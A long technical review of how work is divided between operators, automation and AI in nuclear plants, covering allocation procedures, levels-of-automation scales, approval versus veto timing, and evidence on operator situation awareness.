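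The last row of the table concerns what operators can see. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of a controller that holds the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the reactor's cooling loop. When a small leak starts, the controller replaces the lost water from reserves, and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator then orders more water from reserves that are already empty. A learned controller that compensates for more kinds of fault could hide more of them. The team would have to require a display of how much the controller is compensating, as well as the water level.

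### The objection that people and machines aren't interchangeable

In a well-known criticism of comparison lists, Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) argued that designers who use them assume a machine can take over a person's task while everything else stays the same. In practice, automation changes the work people do. It creates new tasks, such as working out what the machine is doing, and people develop new strengths and weaknesses in response.

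The matrix has this problem too, because the team estimates human performance to choose an agent, and the choice then changes that performance. An operator who adjusts feedwater by hand on every shift will be good at it, but after five years of automatic control the same operator may be slow and unsure.

Pulliam and colleagues called it misleading to assume that human and machine roles are equivalent, because people must keep ultimate control of what they build and need to stay informed when a machine takes over. Price and Pulliam similarly describe people and machines as complementary components rather than competitors. In one step of the procedure, the team can take tasks back from automation if operators would otherwise lose track of the plant.

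Pulliam and colleagues tried out the testing half of the procedure by applying three of its six tests to the heating and ventilation controls of a hypothetical plant, which they assembled from parts of real designs. The evaluators judged that operators had trouble understanding how the fairly simple cooling system behaved, and recommended that operators intervene more often during normal operation. A list of strengths and weaknesses would probably not lead to that advice, because the advice gives work back to operators, who may be worse at it than the machine.

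The reply works only if the team carries out the later steps. The procedure still begins by rating the operator as a component, and the corrections depend on expert judgment with little data behind it. Dickerson's slides on the NRC's review of the field list the effects to look for: operators may disengage when a machine does more, have more to monitor, or distrust the machine and take manual control at a bad moment. Comparing strengths gives a reasonable first guess, but justifying a final allocation also requires testing how people perform in the job it creates.

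### Leftover allocation

Another objection is that designers rarely make the comparison, and instead automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Pulliam and colleagues themselves wrote that designers tend to automate "to the limits of affordable technology" without asking whether they should. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the result in *Ironies of Automation*, also from 1983. The designer sees the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them, but still relies on them for the tasks nobody could work out how to automate.

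*Three laws good* explains how cost produces this result, through a process it calls "residualization." The paper is by Cook, Simpson and colleagues at the maritime division of BAE Systems, a British defense company. Engineers have to verify safety-critical software for every combination of equipment faults it is supposed to handle. A feedwater system with ten pumps and valves, each either working or failed, has 1,024 combinations. To keep the cost down, designers often verify the automation only for working equipment and leave the other cases to the operator.

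The operator is then in a worse position than before. Cook and colleagues point out that automation often comes with a smaller crew, which gets less practice and is left with the hard cases. Project managers may overlook this because the automation runs nearly all the time and the operator's brief share seems unimportant. Cook and colleagues base their argument on reasoning and on accidents involving ships, aircraft and spacecraft. This evidence convincingly explains how leftover allocation happens, but it does not measure how common it is in reactors.

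The 1983 procedure only partly remedies leftover allocation, because one of its reasons for making human performance mandatory is that automation isn't feasible. As a safeguard, the next step checks whether a person can do the job and, if not, returns the function to the designers. Mitsubishi's plan for the US-APWR leaves actions after the failure of the preferred equipment to the crew and relies on task analysis to provide the same safeguard later.

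Leaving the unexpected to people can also be the right choice, because they can improvise, but only when there is time. Cook and colleagues cite Apollo 13, where the crew and mission control used the lunar module as a lifeboat. They had days to get home, while the loss of a feedwater pump leaves 100 seconds.

Learned systems make the problem worse, because the conditions outside their envelope are often rare ones that operators haven't practiced either. To address this, designers should name the agent that takes over the function in each condition the supplier excludes from the envelope, and show that it can do so in the time available.

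### What the NRC's literature review found

The NRC's guidance still rests largely on work from the early 1980s, so NRC staff checked whether later research offered anything better. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper with the initial findings, starts with whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. Unless it is both, engineers have to divide the work. Dickerson published the full review on December 31, 2025.

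The review team searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 unique records. Screening by title left 2,088, and screening by abstract left 638. After reading the full texts and following up the reference lists, the team kept 123 sources. Dickerson's slides give the split by type of method, from which the number of sources for each type can be calculated.

| Type of method | Share | Sources |
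|---|---|---|
| Qualitative: descriptive criteria, no measured quantities | 39.02% | 48 |
| Quantitative: models, simulations or performance measurements | 24.39% | 30 |
| Mixed: fixed categories combined with measurements | 26.83% | 33 |
| Not applicable | 9.76% | 12 |

Qualitative methods are the largest group, but slightly more than half the sources use numbers in some way. Dickerson found no meaningful trend toward quantitative methods over the years (correlation 0.04). The choice of method seems to depend more on the design stage. Engineers can use descriptive criteria when they have only a concept, and measurements once they have a simulator. Few sources mention the Fitts list by name, but many divide work by the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines, typically leaving decisions to people. The review also favors moderate levels of automation and allocations that can change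 during operation.

The review has several limits:

- The team discarded the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 records. This affected broad topics such as function allocation itself. Following up reference lists was meant to recover what it missed, and added 44 sources.
- It covered publications from 1983 to 2024, so it can't include evidence from the newest AI systems.
- Reports by manufacturers and government agencies are often hard to obtain, and these may be where companies describe how they allocated functions in real plants.
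- Dickerson left out research on driving, where people and machines often share control, because the tasks differ too much from running a reactor.
- The team didn't register its plan in advance, which would have let readers check whether the method changed along the way.

The review classifies methods without comparing their results. Dickerson calls all three types effective, but the percentages show only what researchers wrote about, not whether one method leads to safer plants than another.

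### Does AI need a new method?

Dickerson writes in a slide presentation that allocation methods do not necessarily need to change for AI. AI increases the number of tasks a machine can do, which changes the division of work, but engineers can still use the same framework to decide it. In Dickerson's programming example, the AI writes the code and finds syntax errors, while the person chooses the overall strategy and judges whether the results make sense.

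Dickerson reports that Morrow, Xing and Hughes Green (2025) find it inadequate to assign each function to either a person or a machine, because the two increasingly share functions and their shares can change. For example, a computerized procedure may collect and evaluate plant data while the operator oversees it. A passive system may need no operator to start it, but people still have to monitor and maintain it.

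The two positions differ less than they appear to. The 1983 procedure lets a team split a function into activities, so a team can use it for the computerized procedure if the split is fixed. It works less well when the split changes during operation, because the team places each function in the matrix only once per design round. The learned level controller needed three additions: a separate estimate for conditions outside the envelope, a comparison with the conventional controller, and a way for operators to judge a rule they can't read. A team can add all three to the old questions, so "Not necessarily" is a fair answer for AI with a fixed role.

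Passive systems are harder to fit in because the 1983 team chooses between a person and automation, and a tank that drains by gravity is neither. Dickerson also raises this doubt in the slides, and sketches an extra "Region 7" in the matrix for functions that automation or the plant itself must perform. In the published review, Dickerson concludes that traditional methods haven't evolved to integrate people, intelligent machines, active safety equipment and passive features, and suggests assessing them all together.

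The response to a single event can involve automation, a person and a natural process. In Dickerson's example, when a steam generator tube ruptures, the protection system trips the reactor, the operator isolates the damaged steam generator, and natural circulation keeps water moving through the core. The labels are hard to apply, since the review defines natural circulation as a passive feature but calls it an inherent characteristic in this example. The difference matters because people build and maintain passive systems, and they can leave a valve closed or reinstall a part incorrectly.

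Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino (2025) argue that designers of reactors described as safe without human action should examine what happens if people do the wrong thing, as well as if they do nothing. Dickerson also reports this argument.

### The KAIST procedure

In May 2026, Kim and Kim of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) presented a procedure that treats passive systems and inherent characteristics as agents. They designed it for small modular reactors, where operators in one control room may run several modules. It adapts the 1983 procedure and has two stages.

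The first stage has 13 steps and produces a preliminary allocation to one of four agents: a person, automation, a passive system or an inherent characteristic. The team first asks whether an inherent characteristic can achieve the function. If not, it asks whether automation or a passive system is mandatory, and then whether a person must perform the function. The team then follows the 1983 order: it analyzes the mental work, divides the function if necessary, looks for a preferred agent, considers sharing and settles what remains by other criteria. In the last step, it decides between automation and a passive system.

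The second stage has five steps:

1. Check that the chosen agent is technically feasible. If it isn't, divide or redefine the function, or find another engineering solution.
2. Specify what that agent does.
3. Specify what people still do, and whether each role is primary, monitoring or backup.
4. Specify what automated support people get in each role.
5. Make the final allocation, which the team records on a worksheet.

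Removing heat after a reactor trip shows the difference from the 1983 version. An inherent characteristic can slow the chain reaction, but it can't carry away the remaining heat. If the plant must cool the core without electrical power, a passive system is mandatory. In the second stage, the team might have operators monitor the temperature and flow and, as a backup, open a valve by hand if it sticks. Under the 1983 version, the team would have had to treat the passive system as a kind of automation or leave it out.

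The new procedure also has gaps. Kim and Kim give no criteria for the last step of the first stage, the choice between automation and a passive system. They also put all automation in one category, so a team would still have to compare a learned controller with a conventional one separately. Maintenance does not clearly fit any of the three human roles, although people can unknowingly disable a passive system while maintaining it. The 13 steps also omit the 1983 step in which the team reassigns work from automation to operators to keep them informed. The monitoring roles in the second stage partly make up for this omission, but operators may not learn as much from watching a display as from doing the task.

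Their summary of the 1983 matrix also contains an error. It recommends redesigning a function, or accepting it only as a last resort, if the function falls in region Uh, where people perform unacceptably but a machine can do the job. Pulliam and colleagues give that advice for region Uah, where neither people nor machines can do the job. A team that followed the summary might try to redesign an automatic reactor trip that works well.

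Kim and Kim report no trial, case study or validation of their procedure. In 1983, Pulliam and colleagues hadn't yet applied theirs to a real design either, and recommended doing so as the next step. A fairly cheap first test of the KAIST version could have two teams independently allocate the same 20 functions of an existing plant, including some that passive systems perform, and compare their answers. If the teams often disagreed, the procedure would need clearer criteria. If they agreed, simulator tests could then show whether crews can do their assigned jobs.

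## Levels of automation and the authority to act

A level of automation is a position on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, for one task or one stage of a task. Engineers use it to describe how much an operator can do about what they see, which a worksheet leaves out if it records the operator's role only as "monitoring". One monitoring operator may have to press a button before the machine acts, while another only learns afterwards that it did.

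### Four scales

The best-known scale of automation levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on aircraft cockpits, reproduces the ten levels, which the table lists in shortened form.

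| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once the person hands it over | Everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps determine the options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Helps determine the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out after approval | Approving or refusing |
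| 6 | Selects an action and gives plenty of warning before acting | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Nothing certain |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and whether to report | Nothing certain |

At level 5 nothing happens until the person answers, but at level 6 the action goes ahead unless the person objects.

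A single scale of automation can't describe a system in which a machine does nearly all the analysis and a person does all the acting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

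The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) has a shorter scale for nuclear plants: manual, shared, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous. In *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, Choi and Kim (2026) interpret consent as the operator approving each block of automatic actions before it runs, by pressing a button such as "Execute". They interpret exception as a veto, where the system announces an action and performs it unless the operator rejects it within a set time.

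The fourth scale is specific to AI. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, has five "notional" levels, and the agency expects that higher ones may need closer review:

- Level 0: the plant doesn't use AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps people decide, without affecting plant safety, security or control.
- Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person checks the recommendations and carries them out.
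- Level 3, operation: AI makes decisions and operates equipment while a person oversees it.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: AI operates without relying on human intervention or oversight.

### One diagnosis tool on all four

*AutoGraph* (2025) describes a decision support system for nuclear control rooms that includes a fault diagnosis module. The module identifies the fault that started an event, and the operator decides whether to begin the matching procedure. If a similar tool reported a ruptured steam generator tube and suggested the procedure for isolating that steam generator, the operator would make the decision and close the valves.

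| Scale | Position of the tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 3 of 10 | It suggests an action that the operator need not follow |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for acquiring and analyzing information, low for deciding, manual for acting | It does most of the diagnosis and none of the valve work |
| NUREG-0700 | Shared, the second of five levels | The machine assesses the plant and the operator acts |
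| NRC AI plan | Level 2, the third of five | Its advice could affect safety, and a person checks it and carries it out |

The scales disagree more if the tool changes. If it only names the fault and suggests no procedure, it rates near the bottom of the ten-level scale, which covers options and actions, but its level for analysis stays high because it does the same diagnosis. If it diagnoses equipment that has no effect on safety or control, it drops to level 1 in the AI plan. The operator has the same power over it as before, but the plan's levels depend on how much is at stake as well as who decides.

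If the tool can close the valves itself after the operator approves, this is level 5 on the ten-level scale and operation by consent in NUREG-0700. It doesn't clearly fit any one level in the AI plan, because a person makes the decision, as at level 2, but the machine carries it out, as at level 3.

The scales differ most in how they classify the conventional reactor trip. It acts first and reports afterwards, which is level 7 of 10, and it fits "autonomous" in NUREG-0700, but it is level 0 in the AI plan. The NRC explains that a protection system is automation because it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The plan reserves "autonomous" for systems where training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The two NRC documents therefore use "autonomous" in different senses, and a reviewer can learn very little from a supplier's "level 2" label unless the supplier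 names the scale.

Researchers also dispute whether levels and stages of automation predict what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scales are safer for recording how functions are divided between humans and automation than for predicting how well that division will work.

### Level, role, authority and responsibility

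A level of automation describes how much the machine does, but not who else has a part in the job, who has the authority to act, or who is accountable for the result. The table lists each of these separately for an AI system that isolates a steam generator after the operator approves.

| Term | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How much does the machine do? | It selects the action and carries it out after approval |
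| Role | Who does the job, who watches and who steps in? | The AI is primary, and the operator is monitor and backup |
| Authority | Who may act? | The AI may close the valves once it has approval, and the operator may close them at any time |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the result? | The operator on shift and the company that holds the plant's license |

Johnson defines authority operationally, as having the resources to perform a function, and responsibility organizationally and legally, as being accountable for the outcome. Authority doesn't follow from how capable the software is. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that runs computer services, points out that a sophisticated diagnostic system may have permission only to read data, while a simple controller may carry out a recovery action by itself. In a reactor, the trip logic is much simpler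 than a neural network that diagnoses faults, and has much more authority.

Problems arise when authority moves to the machine but responsibility stays with the person. The National Research Council's 1983 chapter *Supervisory Control Systems* described jobs in which automation left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do." Johnson explains that leftover allocation creates such jobs because a person remains accountable for what the machine does and must keep judging whether it is right. If that person lacks the means to judge or intervene, the result is what David Woods in 1985 called a "responsibility-authority double-bind."

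A control switch alone doesn't give an operator the means to oversee an AI system. Suppose the system announces that it will close a valve in 10 seconds, and a trained operator needs 40 seconds to check whether it should. The operator can press "stop" in time, but only as a guess. If they don't, the plant's records will show that they didn't stop the action, even though they had no time to check it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, offers a useful standard: a person who lacks the competence, the information or the time for a decision "is not oversight," so designers shouldn't count that person as a safeguard. It would also be unfair to blame the operator for the valve closing, which should be the responsibility of the people who chose the 10-second delay.

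### Approval and veto in the same 100 seconds

Approval and veto differ in their effect when one of two feedwater pumps stops, leaving 100 seconds before the reactor trips. The requirement set earlier was to restore the balance between water entering and leaving the steam generators within 60 seconds. Suppose that 10 seconds after the pump stops, an AI system proposes cutting turbine power so that the steam generators need less water. The cut takes 20 seconds to restore the balance, and the operator needs 45 seconds to check the proposal. These times are illustrative.

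To meet the 60-second requirement, the AI has to start the cut at 40 seconds, which leaves a veto window of 30 seconds.

| Situation | With approval | With a 30-second veto |
|---|---|---|
| The pump has stopped and the operator responds at once | Balance restored at 75 seconds | Balance restored at 60 seconds |
| The pump has stopped and another alarm delays the operator by 30 seconds | The reactor trips at 100 seconds, because the cut would end at 105 | Balance restored at 60 seconds |
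| A faulty signal misleads the AI and the operator responds at once | The operator refuses and nothing happens | The cut starts at 40 seconds, 15 seconds before the operator knows it is wrong |

The operator is too slow for both arrangements, so requiring approval delays or blocks a correct action, while relying on a veto lets a wrong one through. Extending the veto window to 45 seconds would give the operator a real chance to object, but the plant would then recover no sooner than it does with approval.

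When the operator can't answer in time, the better choice depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the probability that the AI's proposal is wrong, a veto is better when

*p* × (cost of a wrong action) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of missing a correct one).

With *p* at 1 percent, a wrong action would have to do more than 99 times as much harm as a missed one before approval became the better choice. An unnecessary power reduction loses some electricity, while a missed one leads to a trip, which is worse, so a veto is reasonable for power reductions. A veto is harder to justify for isolating a steam generator, because isolating a healthy one takes away one of the paths that remove heat from the reactor. The value of *p* is also unknown once the plant leaves the AI's operating envelope, so the calculation can't justify a veto there. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly restricts its veto level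 to reversible actions with limited consequences, within bounds that people have authorized beforehand.

### Must a person always decide?

Nearly all the papers on keeping people in the loop that Dickerson reviewed for the NRC state that people should keep authority over decisions, and that a person should be the only decider when the risk is high. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. High-risk decisions need judgment, and machines lack it.
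2. The person who decides forms a view independently of the machine.
3. The person has enough time.
4. The person can refuse the machine's advice in practice.

If only the first is true, there is a reason to want a person in charge, but that person may not improve the decision.

According to Dickerson, so many frameworks leave decisions to people because machines lack judgment and expertise. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, finds that more automation improves performance on many kinds of mental work but tends to make decision-making worse. Both claims are about the machines of their time. The diagnosis module in *AutoGraph* identified the initial fault correctly in every test, but this doesn't settle whether machines have the judgment to make decisions, because judgment matters most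 in events that no one thought to test.

The protection system shuts down a reactor automatically, without human approval, even though the decision is high-stakes. This automatic trip is the main counterexample to the view that high-stakes decisions should require human approval. The crew can also trip the reactor manually, but it cannot block an automatic trip.

Defenders of human control can reply that people did decide when the reactor should trip. Engineers chose the trip limits years in advance, with time to calculate and argue, and the machine only applies them. This is a good reply, but it means that a person must decide either during the event or beforehand, by writing the rule. A trained model doesn't meet the second condition, because no one wrote its rule. The automatic trip therefore shows that a machine can safely have authority over a high-stakes action, but not that a learned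 system can. Engineers can still make some decisions beforehand by limiting what a learned controller may do, such as how far it may move a valve, and by keeping the conventional trip as a backup.

Requiring an operator to approve an AI tool's diagnosis reduces errors only to the extent that the operator judges independently. Suppose the tool is wrong in 2 percent of cases and an operator working alone is wrong in 10 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.2 percent of cases. If the operator accepts whatever the tool displays, the error rate stays at 2 percent and the approval step only adds delay. In a real plant the errors would be partly related, because a faulty sensor can mislead both.

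*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that people form their judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. In a control room, the operator could enter a diagnosis before the tool shows its own. This takes time and discipline. Developers of other AI systems haven't solved the problem of "meaningless approvals" either; *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists how to prevent them as an open question.

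The time available to act ranges from seconds to days. No person can reliably decide on a reactor trip within seconds. At the other extreme, Choi and Kim report that the passive system in SMART, a small Korean reactor, can remove heat for 72 hours without corrective action by operators. They suggest less automation for emergency procedures in such reactors, partly because the crew can take longer. Regulators have also long considered whether certain safety actions have to be automatic or can be manual, and the NRC's *Issue 27* refers this question to the agency's work on criteria for operator actions. The answer depends on the function and the reactor, so a general rule that people decide can't assume they have time.

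An operator who refuses an AI's offer to isolate a steam generator has to isolate it another way. Dickerson lists the steps: stop main feedwater to the damaged steam generator, close its main steam valve, close the drain and blowdown valves, and redirect auxiliary feedwater to the others. If the owner reduced the crew because the AI normally does this work, an operator with the authority to refuse may not have enough people to do it.

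How the employer responds to operators' decisions also matters. Oxstrand and colleagues include two kinds of wrongful refusal among the ways people and automation fail together: interfering with automation that is working properly, and not acting on good information from it. Managers have reason to discourage both. But if they punish operators for overriding automation that was right and excuse those who followed automation that was wrong, operators will learn to approve whatever the automation proposes.

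These tests support having a person make a high-risk decision when no one can write an adequate rule beforehand, provided that the person has the time, an independent view and a workable alternative. They do not support having a person make every high-risk decision. If the person lacks any of these three things, naming the operator as decider produces the double-bind, and the designers need to change the plant, the crew or the tool.

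### How much support approval and veto have

Of the 123 sources in Dickerson's review, 111 discuss how to keep people in the loop, and the literature overwhelmingly favors moderate automation. On the ten-level scale, this means level 5, where the operator must approve the machine's choice, and level 6, where the operator can veto it. Level 5 is compatible with the view that a person should be the only decider when the risk is high, but level 6 is not, because the machine's choice takes effect if the operator does nothing.

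The definition of level 6 also varies. In Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. Dickerson describes a system that executes an action, then informs the operator and allows a certain time to intervene. The difference is small for a valve that can reopen in seconds, but if the action can't be undone, an operator who is informed afterwards has no chance to prevent it.

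Agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because many of them share a source. Most of the qualitative methods in the review are based on the same two models, the ten levels (1978) and the four stages (2000). Both models are also much older than current AI.

How well the recommendation to use intermediate levels of automation applies to current AI depends on the reason for it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents these levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they stay aware of the system and can take over. This reason applies to AI at least as much as to older machines, because people haven't changed. Researchers need to retest the claim that machines lack judgment on current systems, since it depends on the technology. Operators can't read the rule a learned system follows,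 so approving its proposals either takes longer than approving those of conventional automation or is a weaker check.

Newer evidence comes from outside the nuclear industry. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) classifies 1,535 responses from software developers by the most autonomy they would accept from AI in their work. The median was approval, meaning that the AI's work takes effect only after the developer agrees. Only 10 percent of responses set the limit at a veto, fewer than the 16 percent that accepted full automation. These results support level 5 much more than level 6, but they measure developers' preferences, not their performance. Developers can also usually undo a bad change, while a reactor crew may have 100 seconds to respond.

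## What operators know about the plant when AI does the monitoring

An operator who has 100 seconds to approve or refuse an action must already know most of what they need to know about the plant, and operators normally learn this by monitoring it. If an AI system takes over the monitoring, they may lose the knowledge they need to check its work. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), the NRC literature review described earlier, concludes that operators of highly automated plants will need new information to stay aware of what is happening.

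### Situation awareness and its neighbors

Situation awareness is what an operator perceives about the plant, understands about its condition and expects to happen next. The researcher Mica Endsley proposed these three parts in 1988. Suppose a feedwater valve sticks and the flow into a steam generator falls 5 percent short, as in the earlier monitoring example.

- **Perception:** the operator sees that the water level is 47 percent and falling, and that less water is entering than leaving as steam.
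- **Comprehension:** the operator works out that the valve isn't opening as far as the controller wants.
- **Projection:** the operator expects a reactor trip in about nine minutes if nobody restores the flow.

An operator can read every value correctly and still misunderstand the plant, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

Workload, trust and vigilance all affect operators' awareness of the plant, but they are distinct from it. Workload is how much of a person's capacity the work takes up. When it is low, operators may use the spare time to follow the plant more closely, or they may get bored and stop looking. Trust is the willingness to rely on a machine, and an operator can trust a monitor completely while knowing exactly what the plant is doing. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare event over a long period. A vigilant operator can notice a falling water level at once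 and still blame the wrong component.

### How researchers measure awareness

Nobody can observe awareness directly, so researchers infer it from answers, ratings and actions.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-simulator questions | Researchers stop the simulator, hide the displays and ask about the plant's present and future condition | Operators who don't remember a value but know where to find it |
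| Self-ratings | Operators rate their own understanding after the exercise | Anything they never noticed |
| Expert ratings | An experienced observer judges whether the crew is following events | Understanding that the crew neither talks about nor acts on |
| Behavior | Researchers record how long the crew takes to notice a fault and what errors it makes | The cause of a slow response, which could be poor training or an awkward control |

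The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known method of pausing a simulator to ask operators about the plant. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a common scale on which operators rate their own awareness. SAGAT comes closest to testing what operators know at a given moment, but the pause interrupts their work, and they can tell from the questions what to watch afterwards. It also needs many questions to give a precise result. If an operator answers 8 out of 10 correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent.

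Experts can rate a crew's awareness of the plant without interrupting its work. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a simulator experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where a process expert pressed buttons to mark when a crew lost track of the plant and when it caught up. This gives a continuous record, but two observers might not press the buttons at the same moments. Oxstrand and colleagues recommend combining objective performance measures with subjective ones so researchers can check each against the other.

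### Estimating awareness with a model

Some researchers want to estimate operators' awareness continuously, without questioning them. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, built a model to do this using 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants. Five experts rated each event on 11 factors, including training, stress and available time. The model combines these factors with skin conductance, an indicator of stress, and pupil size, an indicator of attention. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a computer updates as evidence arrives, to calculate the probability that the operator's awareness is adequate.

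To test the model, 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in teams of two or three to handle a ruptured steam generator tube on a simulator. The estimated probability fell from 0.778 to 0.762 over the scenario of about 25 minutes. Chen and colleagues report that the estimates stayed within 5 percent of the SAGAT scores and that the network is a viable alternative to questionnaires.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The SAGAT scores only range from 0.778 to 0.791, so almost any constant estimate in that range would match them. The network was off by about 2 percent at each point, while a model that always gave 0.78 would have been off by 1.4 percent at most. Chen and colleagues also list SAGAT scores for four points in the scenario, although they describe only two pauses for questions.

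The comparison with self-ratings doesn't show that the network's estimates equal the SART scores. Chen and colleagues call the two "statistically equivalent" after a test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.385), but a test can miss a real difference, especially with only 14 values spread over ten groups. A separate neural network predicted the overall SART rating with an average error of 13.8 percent. Even a perfect prediction would miss whatever operators overlook when they rate themselves, because this second network learns from their ratings.

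The researchers also chose the event reports because they mentioned errors of perception or comprehension, so the reports don't show how often operators under the same stress, with the same training, understood the plant correctly. The model may be useful for choosing which factors to study, but a plant shouldn't use it to decide whether a crew is ready to take control.

### Awareness of the automation itself

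Operators also need to know what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Oxstrand and colleagues give the example of a plant that changes from turbine-following mode, where the turbine adjusts to the reactor, to reactor-following mode, where the reactor adjusts to the turbine. An operator who misses the change may be surprised when the control rods move, even if they understand the plant perfectly.

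When an AI monitors the plant, the operator may know that the water level is falling but not that the AI stopped using one of the level sensors an hour ago.

Engineers disagree about how much of this operators should see. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. In human factors, transparent automation lets people see how it works. In fields such as computer networks, it works so smoothly that people don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues suggest "apparency" for the first meaning.

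Invisible automation can free operators for other work, but it is suitable only if its failure would do no harm or if something else would catch the failure. Skraaning and colleagues discuss MCAS, a function in the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down, and cite emails showing that its developers intended pilots not to notice it. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI monitor that a crew relies on for warnings should not be invisible either, because a crew that gets no warnings could not tell whether the plant was running normally or the monitor had failed.

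### The argument that automation lowers awareness

The case against automating too much rests on four steps:

1. When a machine does a job, the operator no longer uses the information behind it.
2. People pay less attention to information they don't use, especially when other work is waiting.
3. Their picture of the plant becomes incomplete or out of date.
4. When the machine fails, they need that picture and respond late or wrongly.

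The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues use the term "lumberjack effect" for a predicted trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Oxstrand and colleagues also note that the more reliable automation is, the less likely operators are to recognize a failure, particularly when they are busy.

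Each step of the argument is uncertain. An operator who still chooses the action has a reason to use the information, and automation may free up attention that a good operator spends on the plant. Procedures also require nuclear crews to check important values regardless of what a machine has reported. Experiments are needed to show whether the argument holds in a control room.

### Evidence for the trade-off

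The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of a given stage of the work or also took on a later stage, such as choosing an action.

Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team used rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the degrees of automation from lowest to highest, ranked the results in the same way and calculated how well the two orders agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the orders match perfectly, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if there is no relation.

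| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal work is clearer than the loss of awareness. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a decrease with more automation, four found no effect and two found an increase. The team also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of lost awareness. This makes the explanation partly circular, because it uses poor performance as evidence of the poor awareness that is supposed to cause it.

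The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off was strongest when automation went from analyzing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the second figure probably rests on little data.

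If the boundary is real, an AI tool that reports a stuck valve would be safer than one that also tells the crew which procedure to use, because the crew would still have to think about the plant to choose an action. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* similarly ranks an alarm that identifies a specific situation as a higher degree of automation than a general master alarm, and one that also advises a response as higher still. A supplier could therefore move a monitor across the boundary by adding a "recommended action" box to its screen, without changing the model behind it.

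### Evidence from nuclear simulators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the argument in conditions much closer to a real control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its controls. They used a computerized procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. During the task, a relief valve failed to close.

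Jamieson and Skraaning found that operators' awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They also did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after the automation failed. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

The increase in awareness is less certain than it first appears. In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning report a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of the four conditions, right at the usual limit for statistical significance. They also report an effect size of 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that automation explains all the remaining variation. But the statistics for the overall comparison imply an effect size of about 0.11. The 0.30 matches a narrower test for a steady trend, which they mention in a footnote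 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

By contrast, the crews' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, and this result was statistically clearer than the one for awareness.

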